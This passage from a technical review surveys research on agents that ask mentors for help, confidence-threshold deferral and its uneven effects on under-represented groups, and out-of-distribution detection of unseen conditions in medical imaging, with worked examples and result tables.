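The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in the next. Because the sections are narrow, local generalization limits the danger of a wrong action in each one, but the small risks accumulate.

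For example, suppose *L* is 1, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are 25,000 sections. In a run of a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 24,000, which account for about 960,000 rounds, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 100,000, but about 480,000 of them leave the agent with less than a 1% chance of getting through the run. Asking more often does not solve the problem unless the agent keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds, because the same argument works with a larger number of narrower sections.

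### When the agent can ask less and less

The proof relies on the safe action switching arbitrarily from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that the mentor follows a rule from a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in a class can assign every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "treat everyone whose test result is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can be chosen to include or exclude any one patient, but no cutoff includes only the patient with the lower of two results. The guarantee holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular values. It also holds for any inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a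 stricter requirement.

The algorithm asks the mentor for help in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weight of each candidate rule that disagrees with the mentor's answer, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits the risk from each mistake.

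Together, these two limits keep the total risk small. With one feature, an *L* of 1 and a million rounds, the formulas give about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%. The agent asks for help in about 10% of rounds. Over a billion rounds, the total risk falls to about 0.1% and the rate of asking to about 3%. These figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so they show how the risk shrinks but do not predict its size.

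### Actions that change what comes next

A decision often changes the choices available afterwards. For example, a drug that damages a patient's kidneys limits which drugs she can take later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such settings, where an action can make it impossible to return to an earlier state.

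The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one or by asking a mentor who knows. Regret in this model is the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to.

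A state is the agent's whole situation, encoded as a list of numbers, and two states are similar if the distance between their encodings is small. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, size in millimeters would be a misleading measure of similarity, and a suitable encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct this encoding or know *L*, but it needs accurate distances between the current state and the relevant past ones.

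In each round, the agent does the following.

1. A default learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its records of earlier unfamiliar states for those in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is farther away than a set threshold, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and records the case.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

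The agent also asks for help in some rounds at random, so that the default algorithm keeps learning. The search covers only cases with the proposed action, so the agent can ask about a patient even if she resembles many people in the records. For example, it asks if the default algorithm proposes to treat her but the mentor left all of those people untreated.

The proof first shows that an algorithm designed to be given the right answer in every round still works if it is given the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. It then shows that adding the distance rule makes the total added risk of catastrophe approach zero as runs get longer. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the agent's actions nearly always lead to the same next states as the mentor's would, the states they reach diverge only slowly. In a run of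 *T* rounds, the agent's total shortfall in reward is at most *T* + 1 times its total added risk, so the average shortfall per round also approaches zero.

The result holds without resets or prior knowledge of the environment, even when the number of possible states is infinite. But the rate of asking for help may fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each state, the upper limit on that rate shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)).

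| Numbers describing each state | Increase in rounds needed to halve the limit on asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 3 | 256 times |
| 10 | about 4 million times |
| 20 | about 4 trillion times |

A patient's record can easily contain more than 20 numbers. This slowness mainly burdens the mentor, and it protects rare people as long as the mentor can keep up, because the agent queries the mentor about anyone with few similar cases in the records. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with an existing dataset to reduce the number of queries, which would help most for the kinds of people already in the dataset.

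### Mentors who are wrong, late or missing

Both papers measure the agent's regret against its mentor, so an agent has no regret if it copies a mentor who gives a group the wrong treatment. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Even a mentor who is almost always safe could be wrong about everyone in a small group, and the agent would then repeat the error on similar patients.

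The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before any harm occurs, which a driver with about a second to take over may be unable to do. It further assumes that the mentor's action depends only on the input the agent receives. But a real doctor often knows more than the record shows, and may treat two patients with identical records differently. Because the distance between the records is zero, local generalization implies that the two treatments are equally safe for each patient. After asking about the first patient, the agent can then give the second the same treatment without asking, so it may stop asking when the doctor's extra information matters most.

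An agent can also decide when to ask for help by using the value it predicts instead of distances. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose model of the world allows for a very large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent's model predicts little gain from trying anything new and a possible large loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

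One variant of AIXI, an idealized learner that no computer can run exactly, can hand control to a mentor. It provably will not cause an event with a sufficiently short description, such as the use of a drug on a patient over 100, until a mentor has caused it. The guarantee doesn't cover a group that only a long description can pick out, and it is useful only if the mentors are safe.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and must either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives zero reward, while acting can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent knows that the policy works for one typical input and assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from that input. The paper proves that trying the policy without regard to distance can lead to an infinite expected loss. It also proves that if every input is far from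 the typical one, no algorithm can safely learn where the policy works.

Their algorithm therefore always abstains outside a trusted region. Inside the region, it acts until it has enough evidence that acting is harmful for a particular kind of input, so an under-represented group there may suffer the errors that provide this evidence. People outside the region are never helped, and because abstaining doesn't show what acting would have done, the agent never learns whether it could have helped them. This is safe only if doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for a patient who needs treatment.

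### Whether distance captures what makes someone different

An appendix to the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives an example in which similar-looking people need different actions. The mentor takes the same action for everyone except those whose inputs fall in one narrow range, and the wrong action is always fatal. The mentor's rule has a VC dimension of only 2, so it would be easy to learn if mistakes were harmless. But any algorithm whose rate of asking falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a death in a long enough run.

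With a million people, 25,000 sections and 1,000 queries, as in the earlier example, about 40 people belong to the exceptional section. The chance that at least one query reaches any of them is at most 4%. They die if the agent treats them like their neighbors, but if it guesses which section is exceptional, it will almost certainly guess wrong and kill people in another section. Local generalization rules this out by assuming that the danger of a wrong action rises only gradually with distance. A rare condition that makes a standard drug lethal but hardly changes the patient's record violates that assumption.

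A neural network's features can also omit a relevant difference that is plainly visible in the input. Many OOD detectors measure distance between a network's learned features, and training does little to make a network learn features its task does not require. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A standard distance-based detector scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

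Even when the network has learned a useful feature, many irrelevant ones can obscure it. In tests on larger networks, Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, which improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so to use this method for people, designers would need to know in advance who was missing from the training data.

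Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent that could ask for help (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). They trained it on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin elsewhere. When the agent asked for help based on its confidence in its next action, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A detector that used the agent's internal features worked better than the confidence-based method, but no better than asking at random.

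To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for requesting help directly on the new version of the game. One used the raw image and requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other used the agent's internal features and requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). They concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin. Applying a detector to raw images also failed to solve the problem, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

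Asking for help at random also did well in a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on confidence clearly outperformed the one out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tested in 10 environments.

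Asking for help at random may work well in games because an agent takes many steps before it makes a serious mistake, so it is likely to get help before then. A system that reads a patient's scan may have only one chance to ask. If it asks about 10% of patients at random, a patient unlike anyone in its training data has a 90% chance of being assessed without human help.

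## Tests of confidence thresholds on under-represented groups

A system with only one chance to ask for help usually relies on a confidence threshold. Researchers test whether the threshold protects everyone by sorting test cases into groups, raising the threshold step by step, and recording each group's accuracy on the cases the model still answers. A higher threshold usually raises overall accuracy, but it raises accuracy much less for some small groups and lowers it for others.

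### Accuracy by group as the answer rate falls

Jones and colleagues first reported this finding, using five datasets. In the training data for each, some cue usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. They made one group for each combination of answer and cue, such as waterbirds on a land background, and trained standard neural networks without group labels.

| Dataset | Question | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the answer rate falls |
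|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Is this person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | Chest tube or other device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments (text) | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI (text) | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

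The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case. On MultiNLI, raising the confidence threshold until the model answered only half the cases increased the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The next-worst group's error rate fell by more than three-quarters but the worst group's fell by less than a third, and the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

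On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about members of that group when it was more confident. The worst group is usually blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos.

The X-ray dataset comes closest to a decision that could kill someone. The model is usually least accurate for the patients described earlier, who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device. When it confidently clears one of them, its answer passes the threshold and no doctor reviews the scan. Raising the threshold sometimes improved accuracy slightly for these patients and sometimes reduced it.

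About 5% of the training images (5,467 of 112,100) came from these patients, so they were not especially rare. But Jones and colleagues had selected the training images so that the device and the fluid were either both present or both absent in 90% of them, which made the misleading cue stronger than in the original data. The result shows how a threshold can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

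A hospital could not set a stricter threshold for this group alone, because membership depends on the diagnosis. Staff can see that a patient has no tube, but they do not yet know whether she has fluid. The stricter threshold would have to apply to everyone without a tube, including healthy people.

### How confident errors defeat a threshold

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence in a case if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means the model gives two answers equal probability and 1 means it gives its chosen answer a probability of about 88%. With a threshold of 1, the model answers only cases with margins of at least 1, which it gets right, or at most −1, which it gets wrong.

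Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how a threshold of 1 affects three groups with different average margins.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Answer rate at threshold 1 | Wrong answers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% | 159, falling to 23 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% | 309, falling to 67 |
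| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% | 691, falling to 309 |

In the group with an average of −0.5, about 7% of margins are above 1 and 31% are below −1, so the model answers 38% of cases and gets fewer than one in five of them right. The threshold removes 78% of its right answers but only 55% of its wrong ones.

The number of wrong answers still falls in every group, because raising the threshold can only remove answers. If a competent human receives the deferred cases, even the worst-off group has fewer errors than it would without a threshold. But 309 people in every 1,000 still get a wrong answer, and its high confidence could discourage anyone from checking it.

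An operator would have to check outcomes to detect that the model's answers are mostly wrong in one group, because monitoring how often it defers in each group would not show this. The groups with averages of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same distribution of confidence, since confidence does not measure whether an answer is right. The model answers 38% of cases in both groups, but 82% of its answers are right in one and 18% in the other.

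Jones and colleagues prove that when a group's margins follow a bell curve, or any of a wider family of symmetric distributions, the effect of raising the threshold depends on the group's accuracy with no threshold. If that accuracy is above 50%, raising the threshold always improves it, and if it is below 50%, raising the threshold always reduces it. This fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, but their margins were lopsided, with a longer tail of confident errors, and their accuracy fell over part of the range of thresholds.

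Even when a threshold helps a group, it may help less than a random reference would. The researchers compared each model with a reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. Suppose 90% of people are in a group with an average margin of 1 and 10% are in a group with an average margin of 0.5. At threshold 1, the reference would be right about 89% of the time for the smaller group, while the real model would be right 82% of the time. In all five datasets, the real models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. The paper also proves that the worse group must fall short of the reference at every threshold when the two groups' margins have distributions of the same shape, from a broad family that includes bell curves, and differ only in their average.

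### Changing the confidence score or the training

Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a different confidence score that might rank a group's errors better. They ran the network ten times with random parts switched off and treated agreement between the runs as confidence. The pattern across the five datasets was similar, and the results were slightly worse.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares confidence scores for three pretrained models that classify an image by matching it against written descriptions. The models had not been trained on the Waterbirds images, so they could not have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from that dataset. They were still less confident when the background did not match the bird. When confidence was measured as the difference between the two highest raw scores, with a target answer rate of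 80%, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

Using the highest raw score alone narrowed that gap to between 4 and 6 points, but it raised the overall error rate on answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points and did not clearly change the worst group's error rate. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects photographed in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the original score gave a better combination of error rate and even treatment. A score that treats groups more evenly on one dataset can do harm on another, so an operator has to test it on the groups it will serve.

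Jones and colleagues got better results by changing the training. They used group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the network to reduce the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over everyone, so a network can do well overall but poorly on a small group. With the new method, accuracy was much more similar across groups before the researchers applied any threshold. When they raised the threshold, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently, at about the same rate as in the random reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

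Two MultiNLI groups were exceptions. Their accuracy dropped when the overall answer rate fell to about 20%, at which point the model was answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers read the 20 highest-confidence cases in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset. At very high thresholds, a small group's measured accuracy may depend more on label quality than on the model.

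The method requires a group label for each training example, but not when the model is in use. For the X-rays, someone had to realize that chest tubes were a misleading cue and record which training patients had one. The method can't help a group that nobody has identified, and it has no examples to learn from if a group is absent from the training data.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

The most detailed recent test on medical data is in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026). It used MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, public collections of health records and chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. Five models estimated each intensive care patient's risk of 25 conditions, which ranged in frequency from high blood pressure (44% of training cases) to a category of upper respiratory diseases (6%). Three of the models combined records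 with X-rays.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. They then made each model abstain on its most uncertain cases, those with a predicted risk closest to 50%, and measured AUROC on the rest. Selective AUROC summarizes the results across all thresholds.

| Model | Data used | AUROC with no abstention | Selective AUROC |
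|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Records | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| ResNet-34 | X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MeTra | Both | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse | Both | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse | Both | 0.739 | 0.705 |

Average AUROC fell for all five models when they abstained, although abstaining should leave a model with the cases it handles best. The fall was concentrated in the rarer conditions. For the nine conditions present in more than 23% of training cases, MedFuse's average AUROC rose from 0.744 to 0.789, with all nine improving. For the 16 rarer conditions, its average fell from 0.736 to 0.657, and only one improved. The largest drop was for acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly strokes, from 0.856 to 0.560.

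Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration that the usual average does not show. MedFuse's average calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and how often it was right, was only 2.1 percentage points. When they calculated the error separately by true diagnosis, it was 49 points for patients who had the condition and 9 for those who did not. Higher error among patients with a condition was associated with lower selective AUROC in all three models that combined records and X-rays.

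The separate figures are hard to interpret as calibration, however, because they group patients by the outcome the model is meant to predict. Gastrointestinal hemorrhage was present in 7% of the training cases. A model that learned nothing and gave everyone a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall if 7% of patients had a hemorrhage, but its calibration error would be 93 points among patients with one and 7 points among the rest. The model that used only records had almost exactly these errors, 92 and 7 points, with an overall error of 0.6. Its main problem was probably that it could hardly distinguish patients with a hemorrhage from those without one.

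A model that is 93% confident that each patient has no hemorrhage is dangerous even with a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the model decides every case and misses every hemorrhage. Calibration does not prevent this, because 93% of the patients have no hemorrhage. A safer rule would give a missed hemorrhage more weight than a false alarm and defer at a hemorrhage risk well below 50%.

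Selective AUROC can fall even when deferral works. Suppose 8 of 100 patients have had a stroke. A model gives 15 patients a risk of 40%, and 6 of them have had a stroke. It gives the other 85 a risk of about 2%, and 2 of them have had one. A threshold defers the 15, so a doctor sees six of the eight stroke patients. But AUROC falls from 0.83 for all 100 patients to 0.5 for the remaining 85, because the model gives all of them the same score. This drop is about as large as the one for MedFuse. Working out how many patients the real models endangered would require the share of patients with each condition whom the model confidently cleared.

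The researchers also tried three repairs on MedFuse.

| Version of MedFuse | AUROC with no abstention | Selective AUROC | Average calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| Group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.31 |
| Reweighted training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Temperature scaling left selective AUROC unchanged because it does not change which patients the model is most uncertain about. Group-aware priors are a training method meant to keep a model reliable when the mix of groups changes. Reweighted training makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more. Abstaining raised the average AUROC only with reweighted training, but that version's average calibration error more than doubled. An operator who chose between these versions by average calibration would therefore reject the one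 that did best with abstention. Lechuga López and colleagues are cautious about the gain, which varied widely between conditions and was rarely statistically significant for any single condition.

The study also provides little evidence about patients whose age, ancestry or disability is rare, because it shows how thresholds behave when a condition is rare. A patient with a hemorrhage may be typical of the training data in every other way, while someone from a small minority may have high blood pressure, the second most common of the 25 conditions.

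### Lower accuracy, lower confidence and misranked errors

Discussions of this evidence often combine three separate claims about rare groups: models are less accurate on them, models are less confident about them, and models' confidence does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If a model's confidence falls with its accuracy on a group, it defers more of the group's hard cases to a human, as intended. But if its confidence ranks wrong answers above right ones, the threshold accepts wrong answers and defers right ones.

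*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites Jones and colleagues for the growing disparities under abstention and attributes them to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups. But concentrated uncertainty alone does not explain the disparities. In the margin example, two groups had identical confidence, yet the threshold improved accuracy in one and reduced it in the other.

The data do not show that models are generally less accurate on rare groups. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier work had found models failing certain groups, so their results do not show how common such failures are. In the intensive-care data, MedFuse ranked patients about equally well for rarer and more common conditions before it abstained from any predictions.

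Evidence that models are less confident on under-represented groups is clearer but depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Sahoo and colleagues found lower confidence even among images that the models classified correctly, so the models would have deferred on many correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) warn in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that an institution could use uncertainty estimates to justify deferring people it would rather not serve.

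Jones and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for misranked errors, since the worst group did worse than the random reference on every dataset. Sahoo and colleagues found the same in five of six tests on Waterbirds when they measured confidence by the difference between the two highest scores. In one test, the worst group's error rate on answered images was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference. The models were less confident about mismatched birds but still answered too many of them wrongly. On NICO++, Sahoo and colleagues found no clear excess of errors in the worst setting.

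The groups with misranked errors were small, and for them a usually reliable cue pointed to the wrong answer, which could make the model confident in its errors. Rare groups without such a misleading cue may fare better. Groups absent from the training data need separate tests, because the model had no examples from which to learn about them.

### Tests by age, sex, race and skin tone

Few of these results concern groups of people. Sahoo and colleagues warn against using theirs as evidence that abstention is fair to people. Recent medical studies compare demographic groups, but they measure accuracy, calibration or uncertainty separately, so they give only indirect evidence about abstention.

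The largest of these studies, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, differed significantly by race. Differences by sex were significant in only one of the chest X-ray datasets.

At one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6. This can happen when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. A single cutoff then produces more false alarms in that group and tends to miss more disease in the group with lower scores.

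A deferral system that clears everyone below a low cutoff would probably also clear more sick people in the group with lower scores, even though the model can tell sick from healthy equally well in both groups. More balanced data might not help, because Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern after pretraining models on racially balanced X-rays. They suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining. The lack of a significant gap in AUROC does not rule out a small one, especially for the 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, the smallest group in the test data.

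Age has produced clearer differences than sex or ethnicity. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that its model's average calibration error rose from 10 percentage points for patients under 40 to 17 points for the oldest group. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 across the age groups, while no comparison by sex or self-reported ethnicity showed a clear difference. The predicted outcome was also much more common in older patients (60% against 27%), which may partly explain the gap. A single confidence threshold for this model would be least reliable for the oldest patients.

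A model's uncertainty may depend more on where a patient receives care than on the patient's own characteristics. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) found a gap in uncertainty of 15.3% by type of facility, with rural patients the most uncertain cases. The gap was 6.8% by socioeconomic status, 3.9% by age and a statistically insignificant 0.5% by sex. Uncertainty was also 42% higher for patients whose scans were missing. A deferral system needs a model to become less certain when information is missing, but this result does not show that the model would become less certain about an unusual patient with a complete record.

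For skin tone, the main problem is a lack of data. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested the winning model from a 2020 skin cancer competition on 603 images collected later at a New York cancer center. The model's AUROC fell from 0.949 on the competition's images to 0.850. A calibration test detected inaccurate risk estimates for at least one subgroup in each dataset, and age was the patient characteristic most strongly associated with the errors.

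Dominique and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between skin types I and II, the two palest on a six-point scale. The New York images included 22 lesions from people with type IV skin and none from people with types V or VI, the darkest. The model's AUROC for type IV was 0.947, its highest for any skin type, but only three of those 22 lesions were melanomas.

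## Tests of models on patients and conditions missing from training

Researchers test a model on unfamiliar patients by leaving a disease, a camera or a kind of patient out of the training data and including it in the test. A deferral system works if its uncertainty estimate is high enough on those cases to send them to a human. In such tests, the better detectors easily catch images of the wrong kind but often miss an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise normal image.

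### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a cutoff. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual version, which flags an input when the model's highest softmax probability is low. This needs no extra training, but it assumes that a model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and neural networks are often overconfident about them.

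Other detectors measure how far a new image is from the training images. Before a network produces an answer, it turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, its internal features. The detector calculates the average features of the training images and how much they vary, then scores a new image by its distance from the average relative to that variation. If two features both average 10, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other of 1, a value of 15 is unremarkable for the first and extreme for the second. This measure, known as Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for combinations of features. If two features nearly always rise together in the training images, an image with one high and the other low gets a high score, even if each value is common on its own.

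A detector can also learn from known outliers, cases that fit none of the model's possible answers. Designers train the model to spread its confidence evenly over the possible answers for these cases, or to put them in an extra "none of these" class. They hope it will treat other unusual cases the same way.

### Why an unseen disease is hard to flag

A holiday photograph differs in almost every feature from the images used to train a model that reads eye scans. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that filtering out such inputs may be fairly easy, because hospitals take medical images with dedicated devices under standard conditions.

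The same uniformity makes a rare disease hard to flag, because the image shows the same organ, taken on the same machine, and the disease may change only a small patch of it. Most of the image's features are ordinary, and normal variation between people can hide the unusual ones. Checking the model's confidence may not help either, because a model can confidently mistake a rare disease for a common one that looks similar. Researchers call an unseen disease "near-OOD" and a wrong kind of image "far-OOD". An unusual body can be easy or hard to flag, depending on how much of the difference shows in the image.

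### Unseen skin conditions

Guha Roy and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran an early test of this harder problem. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The model learned to name 26 common skin conditions, each with at least 100 cases. The other 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, and the researchers assigned each one to only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The test set had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions that were absent from the labeled training data.

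Here AUROC measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar cases above familiar ones.

| Detector | Learned from known rare conditions | AUROC | Common cases flagged when it catches 95% of unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in internal features | No | 0.681 | 90% |
| Highest softmax probability | No | 0.721 | 81% |
| Confidence spread evenly over outliers | Yes | 0.729 | 81% |
| One "none of these" class | Yes | 0.756 | 72% |
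| A class for each known rare condition | Yes | 0.794 | 66% |
| Five models of the previous kind | Yes | 0.830 | 61% |

The researchers' own method gave each of the 68 rare conditions in the training set its own class and also trained the network to separate rare conditions from common ones. The detector's score is the sum of the probabilities of all 68 classes. A new condition may not closely match any one class, but the network can assign a little probability to many of them.

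The distance method performed worst. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute this to using 512 features, which required more than 260,000 estimates of how the features vary together, while some of the common conditions had few cases.

Even the best detector would leave a lot of work for dermatologists. Common conditions made up about 80% of cases in the original collection. Among 100 patients with that mix, a cutoff that catches 19 of the 20 with unseen conditions would also flag about 49 of the 80 with common ones, so dermatologists would have to see about 68 patients.

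Training on more known rare conditions helped the model flag unknown ones. AUROC rose steadily from 0.731 with 17 rare conditions in training to 0.794 with all 68, with no sign of leveling off. A clinic can therefore better protect patients whose conditions it has never recorded by collecting data on more of the rare conditions it does see.

Dermatologists also rated each condition by the worst harm it could cause if untreated. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.892 for conditions that could kill or permanently impair, based on only 64 test cases, compared with 0.833 for the mildest conditions. For the two darkest skin types, AUROC was 0.943, but this was based on only 28 common cases and 18 unseen ones. To total the harm from mistakes, the researchers counted each wrong answer as 1 and each needless deferral as 0.5. The cutoff with the lowest total caught 92% of unseen conditions, but it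 may be too lax where errors are irreversible, because missing a lethal disease counted the same as missing a harmless rash.

### Unseen findings on chest X-rays

Newer detectors often use large pretrained models that match images with written descriptions. *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detection methods using two such medical models. In the chest X-ray test, the familiar images were normal or showed pneumonia. The unfamiliar ones were X-rays with other findings, X-rays of children, and everyday photographs. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods with one of the models, UniMedCLIP. Some methods appear twice because the researchers varied the number of written descriptions of familiar images.

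| Method | Descriptions | Other findings | Children | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the best match | 2 | 0.542 | 0.468 | 0.276 |
| Confidence in the best match | 8 | 0.542 | 0.784 | 0.846 |
| Confidence from selected layers | 2 | 0.643 | 0.202 | 0.828 |
| Confidence from selected layers | 8 | 0.595 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Distance in image features | None | 0.620 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
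| CLASP (distance in image features and text matches) | 2 | 0.664 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

No method scored above 0.664 on the unseen findings with either model. At a cutoff that caught 95% of them, CLASP would also have flagged 85% of the familiar X-rays, so nearly every patient would go to a human. These figures don't show that detectors have got worse since 2021, because the diseases differ and most of the X-ray methods had no known outliers to learn from.

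The results for children show that a confidence score can change sharply with the descriptions a detector uses. With two descriptions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.202, meaning that it rated a child's X-ray as more familiar than an X-ray from the familiar group about 80% of the time. With eight, the AUROC rose to 0.931. A hospital could therefore reverse how the detector treats a group missing from training by editing a list of phrases.

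Distance detectors separated the children's X-rays almost perfectly, probably because a child's body differs from an adult's across the whole image. But if those X-rays also came from different hospitals or machines, the detectors may have responded partly to those differences. Similarly, CLASP separated the study's brain scans with tumors from the healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.9997, but all the tumor scans came from one collection and all the healthy scans from another, so a detector could have succeeded by telling the collections apart.

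### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty scores

In learned deferral, designers train a model that can answer "defer", instead of adding a detector to a finished model. Training penalizes both wrong answers and deferrals, so the model should learn to defer when it is likely to be wrong. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, suspected that a model trained this way would learn patterns specific to its training data and fail on unfamiliar images. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores.

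The study used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of them from eyes with glaucoma, the second leading cause of blindness worldwide. It used 70% of the images for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for testing, and every method used the same type of network. One learned method trains the classifier and the deferral option together. The other first trains an ensemble of several networks with different random starting points, then trains a small network that takes the ensemble's outputs and either answers or defers.

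The simplest uncertainty score was how close the softmax probability came to 50%. The other four made ten predictions for each image and measured how much they varied:

- an ensemble of ten networks
- SWAG, which draws ten networks from around the point where training settled
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network
- a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of values for each of its weights.

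Wundram and Baumgartner judged each method by its balanced accuracy on the images it did not defer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on glaucoma images and the accuracy on the rest, so a model can't score well by calling everyone healthy. Without deferral, the methods missed many glaucoma images, recognizing between 39% (the Bayesian network) and 71% (SWAG) of them.

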